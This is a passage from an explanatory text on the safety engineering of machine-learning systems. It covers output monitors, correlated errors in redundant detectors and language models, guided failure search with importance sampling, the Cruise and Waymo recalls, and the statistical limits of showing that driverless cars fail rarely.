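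The results changed when Dario and colleagues added noise to the images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of images. The monitor of image properties rejected all of them, while the monitor of internal features caught only 5 of those 82 percentage points. With light noise, the monitor of image properties still rejected nearly every image, although the network was right on about two thirds. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) calls for testing on familiar and unusual inputs together, since most studies score performance on each separately.

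### Detectors that miss the same things

Redundancy means giving the same job to several components, so that one can make up for another's error. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and brakes if either detects someone. The probability that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

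Suppose a system uses two detectors, each of which misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian 1 time in a million. If the second detector misses 10 percent of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. A less accurate second detector can then be the better choice. One that misses 1 pedestrian in 100, but independently of the first, brings the joint rate to 1 in 100,000.

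Misses can coincide even if separate teams build the detectors and never communicate. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 100 is hard to see, and each detector misses a tenth of these pedestrians and no others. Each then misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall. If their misses among the hard-to-see pedestrians are independent, they both miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, as in the example with 10 percent overlap. Eckhardt and Lee published a general version of this argument for software in 1985.

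Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption behind N-version programming in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system compares or votes on the outputs. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases.

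Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the same rates would have coincided on only about 130. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The programmers were students and the task was a single small program, so the tenfold excess doesn't apply to other systems. But it shows that engineers can't multiply failure rates to estimate how often programs will fail together merely because separate teams wrote them.

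Learned models have more in common than those programs, since developers often use similar data, architectures and training methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key.

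Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This matters for any system that treats agreement as evidence of correctness, because comparing models' outputs can't reveal an error that both models make in the same way.

Zoppi and colleagues also describe recovery blocks, an alternative to running every version in parallel. The system runs one classifier, checks its output, and calls the next only if the output fails the check. This can reduce omissions, but an error the classifiers share still gets through if the check doesn't detect it.

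### Losses that reward different errors

Designers can train models to make different errors. For predictions that the system averages, Krogh and Vedelsby showed in 1995 why this can help. If f₁ to f_M are the predictions, f̄ is their average and y is the true value, then

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i(f_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

When the predictions of several networks are averaged, the squared error of the average equals the mean of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the predictions. If a vehicle is 20 metres away and two networks estimate 18 and 22 metres, each has a squared error of 4, but their average is exact. If both estimate 18, each still has a squared error of 4, and so does their average.

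Liu and Yao used this in *Ensemble Learning via Negative Correlation* (1999). In essence, each network's loss subtracts a reward for differing from the average:

$$L_i=(f_i-y)^2-\lambda\,(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

With λ = 0.5, each network has a loss of 2 when one estimates 18 metres and the other 22, and a loss of 4 when both estimate 18.

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues studied nearly 600 groups of networks and found that encouraging disagreement within a group improved groups of small networks but made groups of large ones worse. If every network is already right about nearly every example, some must become less accurate for them to disagree more.

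A reward for disagreement also applies to all examples, but two detectors only need to differ where one of them fails. An engineer could train the second detector mainly on pedestrians that the first one missed, but if the first misses 1 in 1,000, a dataset of 100,000 pedestrians provides only 100 such examples. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar, is often more practical, although a failure of the shared power supply or an error in later processing can still disable both sensors.

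### A fallback also needs a specification

Abstention, monitors and comparison all depend on the system having something safe to do when it rejects an output. Pataricza's *Towards using ML in critical applications* distinguishes systems that can safely stop from those that must keep working. A train can usually stop when two components disagree, but an aircraft in flight can't, so it needs another component good enough to take over. For a car, the safest fallback depends on what has just happened.

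On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise told the US road safety regulator in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to move out of traffic after a side impact. This is often sensible, because a car stopped in a lane can be hit or block an ambulance. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that one camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but that the software did not keep track of her.

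The fallback relied on the car's own perception of what it had hit, so one mistake could affect both the driving and the response to the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay still after such a crash. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

A better specification might forbid the car from moving after it hits a person until it has located that person. The rule would also have to cover cases where the car can't determine whether it hit a person, and staying still can also be dangerous on a motorway or a railway crossing. The refusal cost c in Chow's rule is therefore hard to set as a single number.

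### Whether safeguards only move the problem

Safeguards may just move the specification problem to another component. Someone still has to define what the monitor should reject and what the fallback should do, and the safeguard may itself depend on learned components. The National Academies give the example of a car designed only for motorways in good weather. If the car uses a learned vision system to check for fog, that check will make errors too.

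The usual reply is that a safeguard can be much simpler than the component it protects. A pedestrian detector has to recognize people in any clothing, posture and light, but an emergency brake can follow a rule based on the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors that check fixed rules on measured quantities. The Safety Net for aircraft is an extreme case, since its developers can check every entry in its list of corrections.

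The reply is strongest when engineers can express the danger in quantities that the system measures reliably. In the runway tests, the position check was the easiest to verify, but it caught less than a quarter of the network's errors, because most of them occurred when the aircraft was where it should be. To catch the rest, a monitor has to analyze the contents of the image, and Dario and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks have no straightforward alternative for complex vision tasks. Engineers then have to test how often the monitor and the network fail together.

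## Collecting data on failures that seldom happen

Engineers need examples of situations in which a network and its monitor fail together, both to find out how often this happens and to train the network. The training examples serve as a learned component's specification, so a situation missing from them is in effect an unstated requirement.

### What a data specification should contain

Engineers can specify that a car's brakes must reach full pressure within a fifth of a second, and testers can check it, but nobody can write a similar rule for which patterns of pixels show a person, so annotators label images instead. The labels define the correct output only for those images. The National Academies explain that for all other images, safety depends on assuming that an input between two training examples will get an output between theirs, and some learning algorithms don't reliably behave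 this way.

Examples can also specify something nobody intended. The committee describes a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A network can similarly rely on water to sort the Waterbirds images. Testers can detect such shortcuts by changing the backgrounds and checking whether the output changes.

The National Academies propose that designers start with a catalogue that divides everything the system is meant to handle into scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk or merging onto an expressway. For each scenario and each learned component, they then decide how much data to collect and how it should vary. Liu and Feng's work on rare events suggests recording near misses as well. Part of a catalogue for the braking car might look like this:

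| Scenario | Worst likely harm | What to vary | Near miss to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person crossing at night | Death | Clothing, street lighting, walking speed | Car stops within a metre of the person |
| School bus letting children off | Death | Number of lanes, direction of approach, what other drivers do | Car moves off before the bus's stop arm retracts |
| Plastic bag blowing across the road | Injury from a rear-end collision | Size, colour, wind | Car brakes hard and the driver behind swerves |

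The severity column determines how low the error rate must be in each scenario. Designers can estimate how much data that will take from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. Suppose a detector misses 4 percent of people in the night scenario after training on 1,000 examples and 2 percent after training on 10,000. If each tenfold increase in data keeps halving the miss rate, reaching 0.1 percent will take about 200 million examples. The designers may then decide that adding a second sensor is cheaper than collecting that much data.

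The dimensions of variation are harder to complete, because failures can depend on combinations. Twenty conditions that are each present or absent form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Designers also need unfamiliar inputs to test the monitor that detects them, which the committee calls paradoxical. Engineers who collect an unfamiliar input will usually want to train on it, which makes it familiar. They can hold some back for testing, but the result is valid only if these examples resemble the surprises the system will meet later, and nobody can check that before deployment.

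The committee wants a separate team to set its own data requirements for testing and collect its own data. If the training team forgot school buses, a test set drawn from the same data would omit them too. The committee also suggests having several teams write requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. This agreement is limited evidence, because separate teams can forget the same scenario. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem among programmers, who made mistakes on the same inputs even though they worked separately.

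The National Academies found public datasets for only a very small number of safety-critical applications. They want each new dataset to divide its task into scenarios, state how severe the harm in each could be, and give a range of plausible frequencies for the scenarios. The machine learning component should keep risk below a set tolerance across that whole range. For example, if night driving could make up 5 to 30 percent of use, the component has to meet the tolerance at 30 percent as well as at 5. Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset meets only part of this description, because its ratings combine safety problems with other faults and don't measure how badly someone could be hurt.

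### Using weaker agents to find failures

Engineers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied two simulated agents at DeepMind. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing from a random starting posture, and failed if the body fell over.

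The typical humanoid agent trained for about 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a test as long as training would have had about a 6.5 percent chance of finding no falls. A failure predictor trained on this agent alone would have had only two or three falls to learn from.

Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. Their method has three steps:

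1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much randomness the agent was using, and whether it failed.
2. Train a network on these records to estimate f(x), the probability that the agent will fail from starting condition x.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random, run the finished agent on the one with the highest f(x), and repeat with a fresh draw until it fails.

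The records already exist when training ends, so the predictor needs no extra episodes. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, over five agents of each kind.

| | Random testing | Guided by the predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The saving in time was smaller because the predictor takes time to train. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor.

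A simpler method is to retest the finished agent on every starting condition that made it fail during training. This usually found a humanoid failure in about 10,000 episodes, but for one of the five agents it found none. That agent had learned to handle all its recorded failures but still fell from other postures. The predictor could do better because it generalizes from the recorded failures to similar conditions.

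### Correcting the estimated rate

A search that concentrates on difficult cases will find far more failures than ordinary use would produce. To estimate the ordinary failure rate, testers use importance sampling, which gives each failure a weight that corrects for how often they chose that kind of test. Let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the tests. If cₜ is 1 when test t ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from n tests is

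$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

Suppose 1 starting condition in 1,000 is hard, and the agent fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on no others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random tests will probably find no failures. If testers instead start half of the 1,000 tests from hard conditions, they can expect about 50 failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which is the true share of hard conditions divided by their share in the tests. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

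Testers can choose any q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, and the estimate will still be right on average. The choice determines how much the estimate varies from one set of tests to the next. Uesato and colleagues show that it varies least if the predictor is accurate and

$$q(x)\propto\sqrt{f(x)}\;p(x)$$

In practice, they draw a starting condition at random and keep it with probability √f(x), the square root of its chance of failure. They keep a condition with a 1 percent chance of failure one time in ten, and one with a 0.01 percent chance one time in a hundred. The riskier condition is a hundred times as likely to cause a failure but gets only ten times as many tests relative to its normal frequency, so conditions that look safe still get some tests.

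Those tests matter if the predictor misses some failures. Suppose the agent in the example also fails on 1 in 10,000 of the conditions that look easy, which doubles its true failure rate. About 95 percent of the time, the 500 easy tests will include none of these failures, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the remaining cases, a single failure with a weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to roughly ten times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but testers normally have only one set of tests.

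Estimating the failure rate was therefore harder than finding one failure, and the reduction in episodes was smaller. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agent (14 times fewer) and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (34 times fewer). Uesato and colleagues could confirm the estimates because they also ran millions of random episodes in simulation, which would be impractical with a real car.

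Better estimates also help engineers choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After random testing, 36 had no recorded failures, so the testers had no basis for choosing among them. Testing guided by the predictor led to a version that was more than three times as reliable.

### When weak and strong agents fail differently

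The whole method assumes that weak agents fail in much the same situations as strong ones. In the simplest case, the failure probability is the product of two factors:

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here θ describes the agent, g(x) is the difficulty of the starting condition, and h(θ) is the agent's general tendency to fail. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the finished agent, it provides 100 times as many failures for learning g. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the finished agent, but this error multiplies every prediction by the same number, so it changes neither the ranking of the starting conditions nor their relative share of the tests.

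Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. This wouldn't help with a new kind of failure that is too rare for random tests to find.

The assumption is plausible for one agent that improves steadily through training, but less so when engineers redesign part of a system. An update can introduce a failure that no earlier version had, and a search guided by records from those versions would then focus elsewhere.

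### From simulated traffic to real roads

In traffic, danger can arise at any moment of a drive, so testers also need to control what other drivers do. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. Because critical moments are rare, they cut the uneventful ones from the training data and joined the rest together. They then used importance weights to correct for how seldom real drivers behave this way. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

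One experiment used a real automated car on physical test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. This tests more of the system than a computer simulation alone, but it couldn't show how well the car recognizes real vehicles.

Importance weights correct for the testers' choice of cases, but not for mistakes in the simulator. If hard conditions in the earlier example make up 1 case in 100 on real roads instead of 1 in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, no matter how many tests the engineers run. The simulator can also get the agent's behaviour wrong, for example when simulated rain affects a camera differently from real rain. The National Academies call this mismatch between training and use sim-to-real shift.

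Generative models, which learn from existing images or scenes to produce new ones, can supply examples that would be dangerous to stage. The National Academies suggest using them to create training data and to learn realistic changes, such as changes in weather, so that engineers could verify a network under those changes. A generator can put a familiar object in an unfamiliar place, but someone still has to decide which combinations to request and estimate how often they occur.

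Evidence that improvements in simulation carry over to reality is limited. The humanoid robot and drone that Mestres and colleagues trained in simulation worked on real hardware without further training, but those trials were not designed to measure rare failures. Stroeve's aircraft simulations provide some evidence against such a carryover, because adding realistic altitude errors raised the estimated collision risk of the system that engineers had tuned without them. To check a simulated crash rate directly, engineers would need enough real crashes to compare it with. Recalls provide a different kind of evidence, because they show what happened on the road after a company tested and released a fix.

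### Waymo and school buses

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove past it while children could still have been crossing. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator.

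Waymo's software included a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to make room. Stopping for a school bus and making way for priority vehicles are both sensible rules, but the software put them in the wrong order. The failure was new to this release, so a predictor trained on failures from earlier versions might well have missed it.

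The first known case, on 22 September, was a near miss in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's monitoring recorded the event, although police issued no citation. In October, the company's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over making room. It knew of 12 related citations, issued between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

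When NHTSA opened an investigation that October, it said Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 citations correspond to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. A 100,000-mile trial would have had about a 92 percent chance of producing no citations. Citations understate the problem because many violations never lead to one. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA email to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented by late November. School buses there carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing the stop arm, so the district had evidence that didn't depend on Waymo's monitoring.

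According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin district reported five more incidents that November, after the update, although Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do.

NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a later case in Austin. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped. The recall had corrected the order of two rules in the software, but the immediate cause here was the wrong answer from the remote worker, who served as the software's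 fallback.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents reported during its first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The inquiry is still open. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period afterwards was much longer, so the higher count doesn't show that the update had no effect or made things worse. To compare the rates, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update.

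According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo told reporters that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026. This suggests an improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the first known case in 2025 did not lead to a citation.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo had more trouble correcting how its cars behaved around roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events from that spring. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the zone, had given too much priority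 to avoiding other hazards, or both.

A catalogue with a single entry for "construction zone" would have grouped a closed ramp with a row of cones, although the cars failed at them in different ways. The 13 events also provide less information than 13 independent examples would, because Waymo's cars share software and several can make the same mistake at about the same place on the same day.

Waymo suspended freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available. Driverless cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

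The fix did not prevent eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, Waymo released another update to keep its cars away from closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 incidents.

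California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, saying they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo's new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and still had no final fix at the end of November. A second recall, filed the same day, concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already corrected that problem.

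Keeping the cars off freeways removes the danger by narrowing the conditions in which the system operates. But driverless trips then produce no new examples of closed freeway lanes, so Waymo has to collect them in other ways, such as by having people drive the cars, or by using test tracks or simulation.

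## How much testing shows that a failure rate is low enough

Once Waymo's engineers have a fix for closed freeway lanes, they will need to know how many miles without a repeat would show that the failure is rare enough. The calculation is simplest when the system never fails during the test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. A trial can be a mile, an hour or an image. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

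$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the system would have had less than a 5 percent chance of getting through all 1,000 trials without a failure. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the engineers knew before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

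Under the rule of three, showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours. One aircraft would need about 340,000 years to fly that long, and 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. If a single failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

### Why more testing doesn't reach one in a billion

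In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined several ways around this limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testers can run many copies at once, but 10,000 copies of a system that fails once in ten billion hours would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Testers can also run the software faster than real time, which helps if it receives few inputs. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a system that handles one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to cover ten billion hours of operation. Flight control software handles about ten inputs a second, so it would need more than a million years.

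Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent between the first and sixth bug fixes. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

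*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the failure rate less. In a command and control system analyzed in the paper, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

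They also calculated what a clean record means to an observer with no other knowledge of the system. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours})=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance that the system will run without failure through a ten-hour flight is about 99 percent, but the chance that it will last another 1,000 hours is only 50 percent. An observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the system will probably last a million hours only if they more or less believed it before the test started.

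### Miles without a death

Fatal car crashes are more common than catastrophic aircraft failures, but still rare enough to cause the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match the US death rate, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The rule of three gives 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

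Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 percent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before cars went on sale could not show that they were safe from fatal crashes.

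### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, while running a taxi service in five US metropolitan areas. The table compares its crashes per million miles with a human benchmark.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
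| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row corresponds to about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance can't explain a difference that large. The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be three times the observed one, but that would still be a reduction of about 85 percent.

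Waymo's own researchers designed the comparison and published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Waymo's crash data comes from reports it must file with NHTSA, and the company publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. For human drivers, the researchers used police crash records and mileage estimates from the same counties, restricted to passenger vehicles on surface streets. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, and Waymo's rate should be compared with the second figure.

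The injury benchmark also includes a correction for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of injury crashes. The true share in these cities is uncertain, but the reduction would still be about 74 percent without any correction.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. It is appropriate for measuring how Waymo changes the number of crashes on the road today, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night.

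Front-to-rear crashes, which made up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, fell the least. They dropped by 48 percent, compared with 96 percent for crashes between vehicles at intersections. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car.

The record provides much less evidence about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a 5 percent chance of driving that far without one, so even a record with no deaths would barely meet Kalra and Paddock's standard. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor match for city streets because it includes freeways and rural roads.

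Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Deaths have probably fallen along with that combined category, but we can't tell by how much. Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers cause, but not about failures that only a driverless car would have.

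### Updates, new cities and missing situations

The rule of three applies only if the system and its surroundings stay the same, but Waymo's figures combine many software releases. The company explains that separating the miles by release would leave too few for each one. The total therefore describes an average of past versions, and the next version may be better or worse. The release that made cars drive past school buses caused no known collisions, so the failure didn't appear in the injury statistics. Waymo uses simulation and other tests, not these statistics, to decide beforehand whether a new release is safe enough.

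Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited harm. Engineers can't add failure-free hours after a repair to those from before the repair unless they are confident that it introduced no new fault.

Failure rates may also change when a system moves to a new city. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and its reduction relative to human drivers ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco. None of its five areas gets much snow, so its record provides almost no evidence about driving in snow.

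Miles driven under the same conditions may also not be independent. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day for a month that includes two severe storms. If the fleet has no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure per million miles. But if a flaw in the shared software appears only in severe storms, and each storm affects either every car or none, the month contains only two trials of that flaw, and the upper bound on the chance of failure is 78 percent per storm.

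Situations missing from the tests can cause more failures than all the situations the tests covered. If a car spends 1 percent of its miles in such situations and causes one death per million miles there, those situations alone add one death per 100 million miles driven, about the total rate for human drivers. Engineers can create rare situations in simulation, but *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows that importance sampling can greatly underestimate the failure rate, with no warning sign, if it misses one of the ways the system fails.

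### Starting from prior knowledge

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. A Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, but hardly anyone could justify the probabilities it assigns to every possible rate.

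Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask engineers for much less. The engineers choose a goal ε for the failure rate and state their confidence θ that the system meets it. They also give a lower bound on the failure rate of any real car, since tyres and engines can fail too. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that fits these statements and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

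After a failure-free test, that prior places all the remaining doubt at the rate p that the engineers want to rule out, because a test has the most trouble detecting a system that only just misses the requirement. To claim a rate below p with confidence c, they need approximately

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right]$$

Suppose engineers aim to build a car with a hundredth of the death rate of human driving, and want to claim with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If they are 90 percent confident before testing that the car meets their goal, they need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If they are only 10 percent confident, they need 476 million miles.

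The saving depends on an assumption much stronger than the claim it supports. Under the formula, engineers who start with 95 percent confidence in the goal need no road miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how similar systems have performed. But Littlewood and Strigini show that a good track record adds little. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and engineers know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent takes eight earlier successes. If success means a hundredth of the human death rate, confirming one of them by road testing would take about 27 billion miles.

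The method also requires far more testing if the car kills someone. In the example with 90 percent confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the least favourable prior is one under which a car that meets the goal would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 percent confident, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80 percent confident, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's because the old version's relied on 90 percent confidence that it met the goal, while the new version's relies only on the weaker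 assumption that it is probably no worse than the old one. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city. High confidence is hard to justify for learned components because small changes to their training data or surroundings can have very large effects on a system's behaviour, as the National Academies warn.

### Splitting the claim between safeguards

Engineers can also divide a strict requirement between a main system and a backup. Suppose the main system fails once in 100,000 hours, and the backup fails to respond once in 10,000 times that it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers could support the two figures with 300,000 hours of testing on the main system and 30,000 trials of the backup, instead of three billion hours of testing on the combined system.

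The reduction in testing comes entirely from assuming independence, which the earlier experiments on redundant programs contradicted. Butler and Finelli show that testers also can't confirm independence at these rates. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would still have about a 92 percent chance of recording no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions are independent and underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of a thousand.

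Regulators can respond by limiting how reliable anyone may claim software to be. According to Littlewood and Strigini, under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, no one could claim that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. The rest of the plant's protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

### Proving small components correct

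A mathematical proof can cover every input. For an emergency brake with a fixed rule, engineers might prove that the car always stops before an obstacle if the sensor reports the distance to within half a metre and the brakes slow the car at a stated rate. No amount of test driving could establish this, because it could not cover every combination of speed and distance.

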